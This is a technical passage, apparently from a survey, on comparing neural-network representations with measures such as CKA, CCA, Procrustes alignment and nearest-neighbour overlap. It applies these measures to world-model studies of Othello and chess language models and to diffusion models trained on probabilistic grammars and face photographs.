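The numerator of centered kernel alignment (CKA) adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The score is high when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one network also have a large inner product in the other. Rotating a representation or multiplying it by a constant doesn't change CKA.

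A few strong directions can dominate both measures. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be uncorrelated quantities with a variance of 1. Suppose one network has two units with activations 10*a* and *b*, and another has two units with activations 10*a* and *c*. CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, even though *b* and *c* are uncorrelated. Procrustes alignment also gives a near-perfect match. If *a* were the number of moves played and *b* the colour of a particular disc, a probe for the disc's colour would work on the first network and fail on the second.

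CKA can also be low for networks with the same content. If one network has activations *a* and *b* and the other has 10*a* and *b*, the score falls to 0.71, even though they differ only in the scale of one unit. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is unaffected by such scaling. It finds the best-correlated pairs of directions in the two representations, and researchers usually average the correlations. The average is 1 for this pair of networks and 0.5 for the pair with *b* and *c*. But CCA gives weak, noisy directions as much weight as strong ones, and when a network has at least as many units as there are test inputs, CCA can usually find a perfect match between unrelated representations.

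In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) argue that scores such as CKA and CCA do not identify which features two models share. They broke representations down into sparse features and found that a good mapping between two models' activations did not reliably produce features that matched one to one.

### Which similarities survive calibration

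CKA is rarely zero, even for unrelated networks. If two unrelated networks each have *d* uncorrelated units of equal variance and are compared on *n* inputs, their CKA is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With as many units as inputs, two sets of noise score about 0.5, and wider networks score higher. Gröger and colleagues call this the width confounder in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, and they also describe a depth confounder. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score, so deeper networks are more likely to score high by chance.

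Their correction compares the observed score with scores from mismatched inputs. The procedure keeps *X* as it is, shuffles the rows of *Y* so that each input meets the activations for some other input, and recalculates the score. Gröger and colleagues repeated this 200 times and set a threshold τ that chance would exceed at most 5 percent of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

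max[(observed − τ)/(1 − τ), 0].

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 thus becomes 0.2. When the reported figure is the best match between any two layers, the procedure searches for the best match again after each shuffle, applying the same shuffle to all layers, and sets the threshold from these best scores. Calibrating each pair of layers separately would not correct for the fact that comparing more pairs raises the best score by chance.

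Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of vision and language models behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, with 204 pairs of models and 1,024 images with captions. Before calibration, CKA rose with the capability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45. For Procrustes alignment it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The overlap of nearest neighbours kept its trend, with a correlation of about 0.85 both before and after. The formula for this overlap is

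average over inputs of |*N*_X(*i*) ∩ *N*_Y(*i*)| / *k*,

where *N*_X(*i*) is the set of the *k* nearest neighbours of input *i* in the first representation. Its chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1) whatever the width of the networks, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. Distances between neighbours did not survive: a version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby points showed no alignment after calibration. More capable models thus increasingly agree on which inputs are close to one another, but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

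The hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, because two representations with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours, but two with the same neighbours can differ in overall geometry. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges the criteria in a lattice by strength. The Platonic claim of a common representation is at the top, and neighbour overlap, the evidence for that claim, is near the bottom.

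Bangachev and colleagues suggest why neighbours would match while distances differ. They treat a representation as a weighted sum of vectors for an object's attributes, plus noise. Objects that share many attributes are close together in any good model, but the distances differ because each model weights the attributes differently. Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that results about random noise explain why wider networks look more alike, since extra width may make networks actually more similar by letting them store attributes with less interference. The shuffling procedure preserves each representation's internal structure, so this objection applies more to the explanation of the raw trend than to the calibrated scores.

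Calibration rules out only that two representations are unrelated. Two untrained networks that receive the same inputs may pass the test, so researchers still need the controls with untrained networks and altered rules. The basic shuffle also assumes that inputs are interchangeable. Positions from one Othello game resemble each other, so an experimenter who used several from each game would have to keep each game's positions together when shuffling.

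### When equal outputs imply equal representations

If two models make the same predictions, one might expect them to have the same representation. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove a version of this for a family that includes most language models. Such a model turns an input *x* into a final list of activations *h*(*x*), has a vector *u*(*y*) for each possible output, and sets

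*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*h*(*x*) · *u*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*h*(*x*) · *u*(*y*′)),

where the sum runs over all outputs *y*′.

Suppose two models give identical probabilities for every input and output. The ratio of the probabilities of any two outputs *y* and *z* is then also the same in both. Taking logarithms removes the denominator and leaves

(*u*₁(*y*) − *u*₁(*z*)) · *h*₁(*x*) = (*u*₂(*y*) − *u*₂(*z*)) · *h*₂(*x*).

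If *h* has *d* entries, *d* pairs of outputs give *d* such equations. When the differences between the output vectors in these pairs are linearly independent in both models, we can solve the equations to get *h*₁(*x*) = *A h*₂(*x*), where *A* is an invertible matrix that is the same for all inputs. Since *A* can stretch some directions more than others, two models with identical predictions may have a low CKA score, even though CCA would give them a perfect score.

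The proof requires at least *d* + 1 possible outputs. A language model with tens of thousands of tokens meets this condition, but small worlds may not. In Othello, four of the 64 squares are occupied from the start. This leaves 60 possible moves, so the condition fails for any final layer with more than 59 units. The activations in such a layer can vary at right angles to all the differences between output vectors without changing any prediction. The result also covers only the final layer, and two networks may reach that layer's activations by different intermediate steps.

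The theorem of Roeder and colleagues also does not connect a learned representation with the world, since two models with identical errors would satisfy it just as well as two perfect models. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes a linear relation between two learned representations from one between a learned representation and the true variables behind the data.

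Real models never have exactly equal outputs, and nearly equal outputs guarantee much less about their representations than equal outputs would. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) proves that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while no linear transformation relates their representations. In the paper's construction, the first model's output vectors all have the same length and point in different directions, and each input's activations are closest to the vector of its most likely output. The second model assigns the same vectors to different outputs, and each input's activations move with the vector of its most likely output. As the output vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the same answers, so the divergence shrinks towards zero. The activations don't change as this happens,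 so there is still no linear transformation that relates the two models' activations.

This can happen because KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely outputs. Suppose one model gives three outputs probabilities of 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, and another swaps the last two. The divergence is below 0.002, yet the ratio of the second output's probability to the third's is 9 in one model and 1/9 in the other. The equations behind the theorem use these ratios, however small the probabilities are.

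Nielsen and colleagues also found image classifiers in practice that had similar accuracy but dissimilar representations. They defined a different distance, based on how the logarithms of probability ratios vary, and proved that models close by this distance must have similar representations. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues report that representations came closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training.

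The construction requires predictions that are almost certain, so it is less of a concern for a random process in which every continuation has a sizeable probability. In Othello, however, illegal moves have a true probability of zero, and two good models can differ widely in how close to zero their predicted probability is for each illegal move.

### Choosing a measure

Only probes and distances from *q* compare a model with something the experimenter knows about the world or the data. CKA, Procrustes alignment and neighbour overlap compare models only with each other. The crossed experiment can use any of these measures, as long as the experimenter calculates it separately for same-sample and separate-sample pairs.

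| Question | Measure | Baseline or check |
|---|---|---|
| Do two models make the same mistakes on questions with one right answer? | CAPA, or matching answers when both are wrong | Questions of similar difficulty |
| Has a model learned the data distribution? | KL divergence or Hellinger distance from *q* | Zero for a perfect model |
| Do two models err in the same direction? | Average product of their errors | Zero for separate-sample pairs without bias |
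| Does a representation contain a known quantity? | Probe tested on new inputs | Probe on an untrained network |
| Do two representations have the same overall geometry? | Calibrated CKA or Procrustes alignment | Untrained networks and altered rules |
| Do two models treat the same inputs as close? | Overlap of nearest neighbours | *k*/(*n* − 1), then the same controls |
| Does a linear map turn one representation into the other? | CCA | Shuffled inputs, with far more inputs than units |

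## Othello and chess

From any list of Othello moves, a short program can calculate the state of all 64 squares and every legal next move. A program can do the same for chess. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), a forerunner of the Othello research, proposed testing language models on chess because the experimenter always knows the exact position. Some chess notations write a move as the square a piece leaves followed by the square it reaches. An experimenter can end the list after the first of these squares and check whether the model outputs a square that the piece can reach.

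Two models can agree about part of this truth without agreeing about the rest. Different orders of the same moves often lead to the same board, and different boards often have the same legal moves. A model can therefore predict legal moves well without distinguishing every board.

The data distribution is less certain, because descriptions of it differ. The Othello study by Li and colleagues describes its random games as a uniform sample of the ends of the game tree, which makes every complete game equally likely. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studies the same network but describes its training moves as chosen uniformly from the legal ones. If one of two legal moves leads to three possible complete games and the other leads to one, the first move has a probability of 3/4 under Li and colleagues' description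 and 1/2 under the other. The boards and legal moves are the same either way, but comparing a model's probabilities with *q* requires knowing which procedure produced the games.

### Reading the board from Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues started this line of research in 2022 with Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network. They trained one version on random games and another on championship games. At best, a flexible probe misread 1.7 percent of squares in the first and 9.4 percent in the second. Both error rates were far lower than for an untrained network, so both trained networks carried information about the board, though with different accuracy. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 seeds and found standard deviations of at most 0.1 percentage points. However, they seem to have retrained only the probes, so the repeats do not show how much two Othello networks would differ.

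A probe may find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the activations and observed the effect on the predictions. They took a partial game and chose one square to change, for instance by turning a white disc on E6 black. Starting at a middle layer, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They made the same adjustment at every later layer, because those layers also use activations that the first change did not reach. The rest of the network then ran as usual.

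If the altered board had *N* legal moves, the researchers took the network's *N* most likely moves and counted as errors the illegal moves in this list and the legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 positions that can occur in play, the average number of errors was 2.68 without the intervention and 0.12 with it. Over 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorized games cannot explain the second result, because no training game contained such a position.

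Li and colleagues used the same technique to test how the predictions of the two trained networks depend on the board. They changed one square at a time and measured how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, which fits the fact that expert players consider the whole board. So two networks that learn the same rules can use the board differently if their training games come from different distributions.

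Linear probes performed poorly in the original study, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly. Nanda and colleagues found that it did, with each square represented relative to the player about to move instead of by color. A linear probe that classified squares as "mine", "yours" or empty was 99.6 percent accurate, compared with about 75 percent for one that classified them as black, white or empty.

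Some algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let *s* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then *s* × *t*. A linear probe can add activations that represent *s* and *t*, but it cannot multiply them. If one network represented *s* and another represented colour, using a linear probe for colour would make it seem that only the second had learned the board.

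Nanda and colleagues then edited the network's representation of the board by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or empty to the activations. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Their baseline for the probes, a linear probe on an untrained network, was right at most 37 percent of the time, whereas always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game would be right 61.8 percent of the time. The baseline is therefore a poor guide to how much of the probes' 99.6 percent accuracy came from training.

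These results confirm and refine the earlier ones but do not replicate them in a second network. Nanda and colleagues used the weights Li and colleagues had published, so both studies describe the same training run on the same sample.

### Aligning different architectures

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, directly compared separately trained Othello models. They trained seven language-model designs (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on lists of moves. Some designs use separate parts of the network to process input and produce output, while others use one part for both. They trained each design both from scratch and from a version already trained on ordinary text. The games came from Li and colleagues' two collections, with 10,000 games from each set aside for validation and another 10,000 for testing.

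Training on text did not generally help, and for many designs it led to more illegal moves. The amount of Othello data mattered far more. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of illegal top predictions among the seven models that were not trained on text.

| Training games | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20.9–49.8% | 35.6–73.6% |
| 20,000 | 4.8–17.7% | 23.7–37.8% |
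| 200,000 | – | 13.6–21.2% |
| 2 million | – | 7.7–16.3% |
| Full collection | 3.6–5.7% | below 0.1% |

These figures help explain why Othello-GPT did so much better on random games than on championship games. At 20,000 games, every model chose fewer illegal moves when trained and tested on human games than on random games, so the advantage of the random collection seems to come from its size. In collections of the same size, human games may be easier to predict because players repeat popular openings, which makes the test games more similar to the training games.

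Yuan and Søgaard compared two models' representations by taking their final-layer activations after the same moves of the same game. The supervised version of their method applied Procrustes alignment repeatedly to matching pairs of activations from 1,000 games to map one model's activations onto the other's. The unsupervised version started without matching pairs. It trained a separate network to tell which model an activation came from, while adjusting the mapping to make this difficult, and then refined the mapping with Procrustes alignment on the best-matching pairs. The score for both versions was the average cosine similarity of the aligned activations on test games, where 100 percent means that the vectors point in the same direction.

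| Pair of models | Championship, supervised | Random, supervised | Championship, unsupervised | Random, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and BART | 81.4 | 93.1 | 80.3 | 91.3 |
| GPT-2 and T5 | 83.0 | 85.0 | 76.4 | 80.1 |
| BART and T5 | 69.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 81.1 |
| GPT-2 and Mistral | 90.3 | 77.2 | 80.3 | 82.6 |
| BART and Mistral | 88.0 | 79.1 | 96.1 | 97.2 |
| LLaMA-2 and Mistral | 80.1 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 72.6 |
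| Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 | 84.2 | 80.1 | 81.3 | 84.9 |

Yuan and Søgaard take these scores as evidence that different architectures converge on shared knowledge of the game. They think the scores support a learned model of the board more strongly than the earlier probes did. But the aligned models had trained on only 20,000 games each. Those trained on random games still chose an illegal move between 26.8 and 37.8 percent of the time, and those trained on championship games between 14.8 and 17.7 percent. An untrained Othello-GPT did so 93 percent of the time, so the models had learned much about the game, but none had mastered its rules.

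The alignment scores also do not track how well the models learned the rules. The supervised score, averaged over the seven pairs, is 82.3 percent for championship games and 81.9 percent for random games, although the models trained on random games made about twice as many illegal moves. A better test would repeat the alignment with models trained on the full random collection, which choose illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time. If knowledge of the rules produces the alignment, their scores should be well above those of the models trained on 20,000 games.

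In the comparison of BART and Mistral on random games, the alignment without matching pairs scored 97.2 percent and the one with matching pairs 79.1 percent. This raises a different doubt, because extra information about which activations belong together should not normally make the match so much worse. The gap may arise because cosine similarity can be high when very little of the content matches. Suppose that every activation vector in both models is the sum of a fixed vector of length 2 and a perpendicular, game-dependent vector of length 1. A mapping that lines up only the fixed vectors gives an average similarity of 4/5, or 80 percent, even if the game-dependent parts are unrelated. Subtracting each model's average activation would remove this effect, but the published procedure does not list such a step.

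The number of moves played could have a similar effect. Activations after five moves may differ from activations after fifty in any network that processes sequences, whatever the board looks like. Yuan and Søgaard plotted the 60 steps of one random game for several models and found similar paths, but a shared count of moves could also produce that similarity. An experimenter could check by pairing move 20 of one game with move 20 of another. If the score hardly fell, it would depend little on the board position.

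Yuan and Søgaard report no alignment score for untrained networks, so we don't know how much of the alignment comes from the architecture. This matters especially for LLaMA-2 and Mistral, because they trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, for these two models. They describe the rest of Mistral's weights as fixed. They measured alignment on versions of the models that had not been trained on text. If the weights outside the adapter also stayed fixed in those versions, most of each network kept its random starting values, and a high score would be little evidence of what the models had learned.

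They also report no repeats with other seeds and no models trained on different sets of 20,000 games. Each pair probably consists of two different architectures trained on the same games, so their agreement could come from the rules of Othello, the quirks of those 20,000 games, or a learning bias common to all the architectures. The scores do not compare any model with the actual board, so they cannot measure how much of what the models share is true.

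### Same board, same continuations

Checking whether a model's top prediction is a legal move is a weak test of whether the model has learned the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A column is a legal choice until it fills up. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 holds no information about the grid, but if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its choice is legal in more than 99 percent of positions. Two such models would agree perfectly, and both would get nearly perfect scores on this test.

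Vafa and colleagues looked further ahead, using two tests based on a theorem by the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode. The theorem implies that in a game with a finite number of positions, any two positions that differ in a way that matters to future play have some continuation, possibly many moves long, that is legal from one and illegal from the other.

The compression test uses two different move sequences that lead to the same board. The experimenter samples up to 30 continuations from the model after the first sequence, then checks whether the model also accepts them after the second. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1 percent. The pair scores 1 if the model accepts all the continuations and 0 otherwise.

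The distinction test uses two move sequences that lead to different boards. A continuation distinguishes the boards if it is legal from one and illegal from the other. The model treats a continuation as distinguishing if it accepts the continuation after one sequence and rejects it after the other. Recall is the share of distinguishing continuations that the model treats as distinguishing, and precision is the share of continuations the model treats as distinguishing that really are.

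Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to the two trained networks of Li and colleagues and to an untrained network.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games behaves almost as if it had the correct board. The one trained on championship games almost never gives the same continuations for two move sequences that reach the same board, and it does no better on this test than an untrained network.

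The second network may still have a record of the board despite its score of zero, since the probes of Li and colleagues read most squares from its activations. In human games, the next move can depend on how the players reached a position, because someone who has played badly so far is more likely to play badly again. A model that matched the distribution of championship games exactly could therefore give a weak but legal move a probability of 2 percent after one sequence and 0.5 percent after another. It would fail the compression test, which measures distance from the rules of Othello rather than from *q*, without making any error about its own training data. The test also drew its boards from simulated random games, which few championship players would produce.

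A second experiment did not use the probability threshold. Vafa and colleagues had each network complete games with its own top predictions but sometimes replaced a prediction with a random legal move. Without replacements, both networks completed every game legally. When each move had a 1 percent chance of replacement, the championship network completed 66 percent of games legally, and with a 10 percent chance it completed 5 percent. The network trained on random games completed at least 97 percent of games legally in these tests.

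The first drop is larger than it looks. The chance that no move is replaced in a 60-move game is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent. Since the network made no illegal moves in undisturbed games, nearly all of its failures must have come from the other 45 percent. It therefore failed in roughly three quarters of the games with a replacement, often after a single unexpected move.

Researchers comparing two models should include unfamiliar positions in their tests. In undisturbed games, the championship and random networks both appear to follow the rules perfectly, and the difference between them shows only in unfamiliar positions. The experiment included one network per collection, so it cannot show whether two championship networks would fail in the same positions. It also does not separate the effect of human strategy from the effect of having far fewer games.

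### Agreement on legal moves instead of boards

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examined what trained networks carry over to new tasks. In their test, the inductive bias probe, they gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, then fine-tuned a network (trained it further) on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and compared the network's predictions for other move sequences. If the network generalizes from the board, its predictions should always match for two sequences that lead to the same board, and match only as often as chance for two that lead to different boards.

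The test gives one score for treating the same board alike and another for treating different boards differently, each with a maximum of 1. All test sequences were reorderings of one set of ten opening moves. Without this restriction, a network could score well just by recognizing which moves a sequence contained.

The study used five architectures: two older recurrent designs (RNN and LSTM), a transformer (the design behind GPT models), and two newer state-space designs (Mamba and Mamba-2). After the networks were trained on 20 million random games, their top predictions were legal 99.2 to 99.9 percent of the time. The table compares them with networks that started from random weights and were trained only on the small labelled sets.

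| Architecture | Same board alike: untrained | Same board alike: trained | Different boards apart: untrained | Different boards apart: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

On the first score, the untrained networks ranged from 0.23 to 0.71 and the trained ones only from 0.56 to 0.70, so training on Othello made the five architectures more alike. Training also lowered every architecture's second score, which means they became less likely to separate different boards.

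Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards with the same legal moves, since the original training required only legal moves. They split the second score according to whether two different boards had the same legal moves. For the transformer, the score was 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. The other four architectures showed the same pattern. They also fine-tuned networks to predict the whole board. Incorrectly predicted boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the true ones.

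The networks' agreement reflects something real, because the rules of Othello determine which boards have the same legal moves. But different boards can have the same legal moves, so a researcher who found that all five architectures represented two positions alike might wrongly infer that the positions were identical. All five networks also trained on the same games, so the study does not separate the effect of the task from the effect of the sample.

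This finding is compatible with the accuracy of the linear probes. Nanda and colleagues showed that a network's activations contain the state of the board, while the inductive bias probe measures which information a network uses when it learns a new task from few examples. With 500 labelled examples instead of 100, the trained networks' scores for separating different boards rose to between 0.83 and 0.93. Training on Othello also helped every architecture learn real properties of the board. For example, it raised a transformer's accuracy at telling which colour had more discs from 75.4 percent to 95.6 percent.

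### A collection of local rules

Two networks could represent the same board but calculate it in different ways. A person normally updates an Othello board with the same disc-flipping rule everywhere, whereas Othello-GPT seems to combine many rules that each apply to a small part of the board. Vafa and colleagues relate their results to this account of the network as a "bag of heuristics".

In one of Othello-GPT's rules, a single unit in the second layer pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It also responds when the disc on B4 or C4 belongs to the wrong player, in which case other units have to correct the result in later layers.

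The network's predictions of legal moves depend on similar local detectors. A move is legal when it traps a straight line of enemy discs between the new disc and a friendly one. There are 1,036 such patterns on the board, 15 to 18 for each square. In the middle and later layers, several hundred units each respond almost only to patterns that make one particular move legal. Switching off such a unit in the fourth to seventh layers lowers the probability of its move by about 1.5 percent on average and hardly affects other moves. Switching one off in the eighth and final layer raises the probability of its move by about 15 percent on average, so units in that layer suppress their moves. These results don't rule out a more general algorithm elsewhere in the network.

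Nanda and colleagues found a further sign that the network uses several methods. They compared the first layer that gave the correct board with the first that gave the correct legal moves. From about the middle of a game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. When few empty squares remain and most of them are legal, a network may be able to predict the moves without working out the whole board. It still uses the board in such positions, however, since changing the board in its activations changed its predictions in the expected way.

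The network has to learn each local rule from the games in which its pattern occurs, so networks trained on any large sample should learn similar rules for common patterns. Rare patterns might appear in one sample and be almost absent from another. If so, two networks trained on separate samples would agree on ordinary positions and differ on unusual ones, while two trained on the same sample would share more of their rare mistakes. Testing this prediction requires comparing several networks, but most of these studies examined a single set of weights.

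### Rules, habits and strong moves in chess

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network on real chess games as plain text, one character at a time. Linear probes could recover the board from the network's activations, and editing the board encoded there changed its predictions to match. The activations also contained an estimate of the players' skill, which helps predict the next move because strong and weak players choose differently. The network could not have learned this from random games. Karvonen found a direction in the activations that corresponds to skill and added it during play, which raised the network's win rate by up to 2.6 times.

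Two models trained on human games may therefore agree because both have learned which moves are legal, because both reproduce what people usually play, or because both find objectively strong moves. An invented position with three legal moves and one illegal move illustrates how to distinguish these explanations.

| Move | Random legal play | Human games | Best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0.7 | 0 |
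| B | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| D (illegal) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If two models both give D almost no probability, they agree on a rule, or at least on its result here. If both choose A, they agree on a mistaken human habit, but a researcher who knew only the legal moves would count this as a success for both. If both choose C, copying the most common move cannot explain it. But if C is popular among strong players, a model that estimates skill could choose it because it is popular, just as an ordinary model chooses A. The experimenter would have to compare the models with players of the same estimated strength before concluding that the models had worked out the best move. Some chess models do outplay the players in their training data.

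Agreement on legal moves, human habits and strong moves must each be checked against a different standard. The rules determine which moves are legal. Human habits can be measured by counting the moves people played, but the counts are uncertain because most positions beyond the opening occur only once or a few times. Identifying strong moves requires a solution of the game or a reliable engine. Yuan and Søgaard cite a recent proof of an optimal strategy for Othello, but chess has no such solution, and two models could share an error with the engine used to evaluate them.

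Chess engines that learn by playing against themselves offer another comparison, because they do not copy human players. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied one such engine, Leela Chess Zero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They found that its network represents strong moves several steps ahead, and that its choice in some positions depends on those representations. If Leela and a model trained on human games both chose a move that people rarely play, human habit would be an unlikely cause. Agreement on a popular move would be harder to interpret, since many moves are popular because they are good.

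### Separate games, seeds and architectures

The Othello studies above contain only parts of the crossed design, which would train several architectures on each of several separate samples of games. Li and colleagues varied the source of the games, Yuan and Søgaard varied the architecture and the number of games, and Vafa and colleagues compared five architectures with untrained versions of each. None of them reports training one architecture on separate samples from the same distribution.

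Li and colleagues' existing set of 20 million random games could be divided into ten separate samples of 2 million. Training three architectures with four seeds on each of four samples would require 48 networks. At 2 million games, the seven designs of Yuan and Søgaard still produced illegal moves about 8 to 16 percent of the time, which leaves plenty of errors to compare. Training on samples of 20,000 games would take much less computation and would show whether the agreement Yuan and Søgaard measured depends on using the same games.

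Illegal moves are especially informative in this experiment because randomly generated games contain none, so networks that predict the same illegal move cannot have copied an error from the data. If two networks of one architecture chose the same illegal move only when trained on the same sample, the cause would be a quirk of that sample. If they did so just as often after training on separate samples, the cause would be a learner bias, which includes the effect of having too few games to learn the rule. Comparing architectures would then show whether one design or several have the bias.

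To make the same comparisons for the board, the experimenter could fit a probe to one network and test it on another after aligning the two, with untrained networks and networks trained on a variant of Othello as controls. The compression test would show whether two networks fail on the same pairs of move sequences. If networks trained on separate samples of Othello games shared an accurate record of the board, and networks trained on the variant did not share it in positions where the two games differ, the rules of Othello would best explain the agreement.

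Human games would need more care. The championship collection has 132,588 games, enough for six samples of 20,000 with about 12,000 left for testing. But the same players and openings recur throughout, so randomly divided samples would be less independent than they appear. Dividing the games by player would help, but players also learn from one another. A shared preference for a weak but legal move would therefore still appear in every sample, and only comparing the games with random games or best play would identify it as a human habit.

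## Probabilistic grammars and separate training samples

Researchers have used grammars to compare models that share an architecture but were trained on separate samples from the same distribution. The Othello studies did not make this comparison.

### A small grammar

A probabilistic context-free grammar generates a string by replacing hidden symbols until only visible symbols remain. Each hidden symbol has one or more rules for replacing it with a sequence of symbols, and each rule has a probability. "Context-free" means the choice of rule does not depend on the neighbouring symbols.

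In the example below, the generator picks A, B or C with equal probability. It replaces that symbol with two symbols from D, E and F, then replaces each of those with two visible symbols. Every hidden symbol has two rules, each with probability 1/2.

| Hidden symbol | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | D E | F D |
| B | E F | D D |
| C | F F | E E |
| D | x y | z z |
| E | x x | y z |
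| F | y x | z y |

Suppose the generator picks A and replaces it with D E, then replaces D with zz and E with xx. The resulting string, zzxx, has probability 1/3 × (1/2)³ = 1/24. No two hidden symbols share a replacement, so each string has only one derivation. The grammar produces 24 of the 81 possible four-letter strings, all with equal probability.

Of the other 57 strings, 45 contain an illegal pair, such as yy. In the remaining 12, both pairs are legal but the upper rules are broken. For example, xxxy consists of xx, which comes from E, and xy, which comes from D, but no symbol produces E D. A learner that had learned only the lower rules would accept 36 strings, a third of them wrongly.

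### The random hierarchy model

The random hierarchy model is a family of grammars with this regular shape. Four numbers describe each grammar:

- the depth *L* is the number of levels of rules
- the branching factor *s* is the number of symbols that each rule produces
- the vocabulary size *v* is the number of different symbols at each level
- *m* is the number of rules for each hidden symbol.

The *m* replacements for one hidden symbol are called synonyms because they all stand for that symbol. The experimenter draws the rules at random once and keeps them fixed. All the rules for a symbol are equally likely, and no two symbols share a replacement. The example above has *L* = 2, *s* = 2, *v* = 3 and *m* = 2.

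Every string has *d* = *s*^*L* symbols, and the number of different strings is

*v* × *m*^((*d* − 1)/(*s* − 1)).

The exponent is the number of times the generator applies a rule. In the example it is 3, which gives 3 × 2³ = 24 strings. Level 1 contains the rules that produce visible symbols, and level *L* contains the rules at the top.

### Diffusion models and the exact answer

The main experiments use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. The training procedure corrupts each clean example by a random amount. For a photograph, it adds random numbers to the pixels, and for a string, it may replace some symbols with random ones. The network then estimates the original from the corrupted version. To generate a new example, the user starts with pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise at each step.

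For strings, the network assigns a probability to every possible original symbol at each position. The best output is the true probability of each original symbol, given the whole corrupted string. The belief propagation algorithm calculates these probabilities exactly for a known grammar of this kind, but nobody can calculate them for photographs or ordinary text.

Suppose noise has erased the last letter of a string from the example grammar, leaving yzx and a gap. The first pair, yz, comes from E. The second pair starts with x, so it is either xy, from D, or xx, from E. The upper rules allow E E but not E D, so the missing letter must be x.

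Belief propagation does the same kind of reasoning with probabilities. It first works up from the visible symbols, calculating how well each possible value of a hidden symbol explains the symbols below it. It then works back down, adding the evidence from the rest of the string. Because the derivation tree has no loops, the algorithm counts each piece of evidence only once, and the result is exact.

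### Separate samples of photographs

Before the experiments on grammars, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues ran one on photographs, reported in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2023). They removed duplicates from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces, drew two non-overlapping subsets and trained a network on each. Both networks then generated images from the same starting noise. They repeated the experiment with subsets of 1 to 100,000 photographs.

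With up to 100 photographs, each network reproduced images from its own subset. With 1,000, the generated images resembled training photographs but were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled the photographs in either subset.

The networks had no training photographs in common, so quirks of a single subset cannot explain this match. But both subsets came from CelebA, so they shared any systematic error in how it represents human faces. The networks could also share a learner bias.

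Kadkhodaie and colleagues are explicit about this limit. They define generalization as near-zero variance between models trained on different samples, a definition they call "agnostic to model bias". They also derive an inequality that shows what a complete test would need:

KL(*p*, *p*_model) ≤ ∫ [MSE(*f*, σ²) − MSE(*f*\*, σ²)] σ⁻³ dσ.

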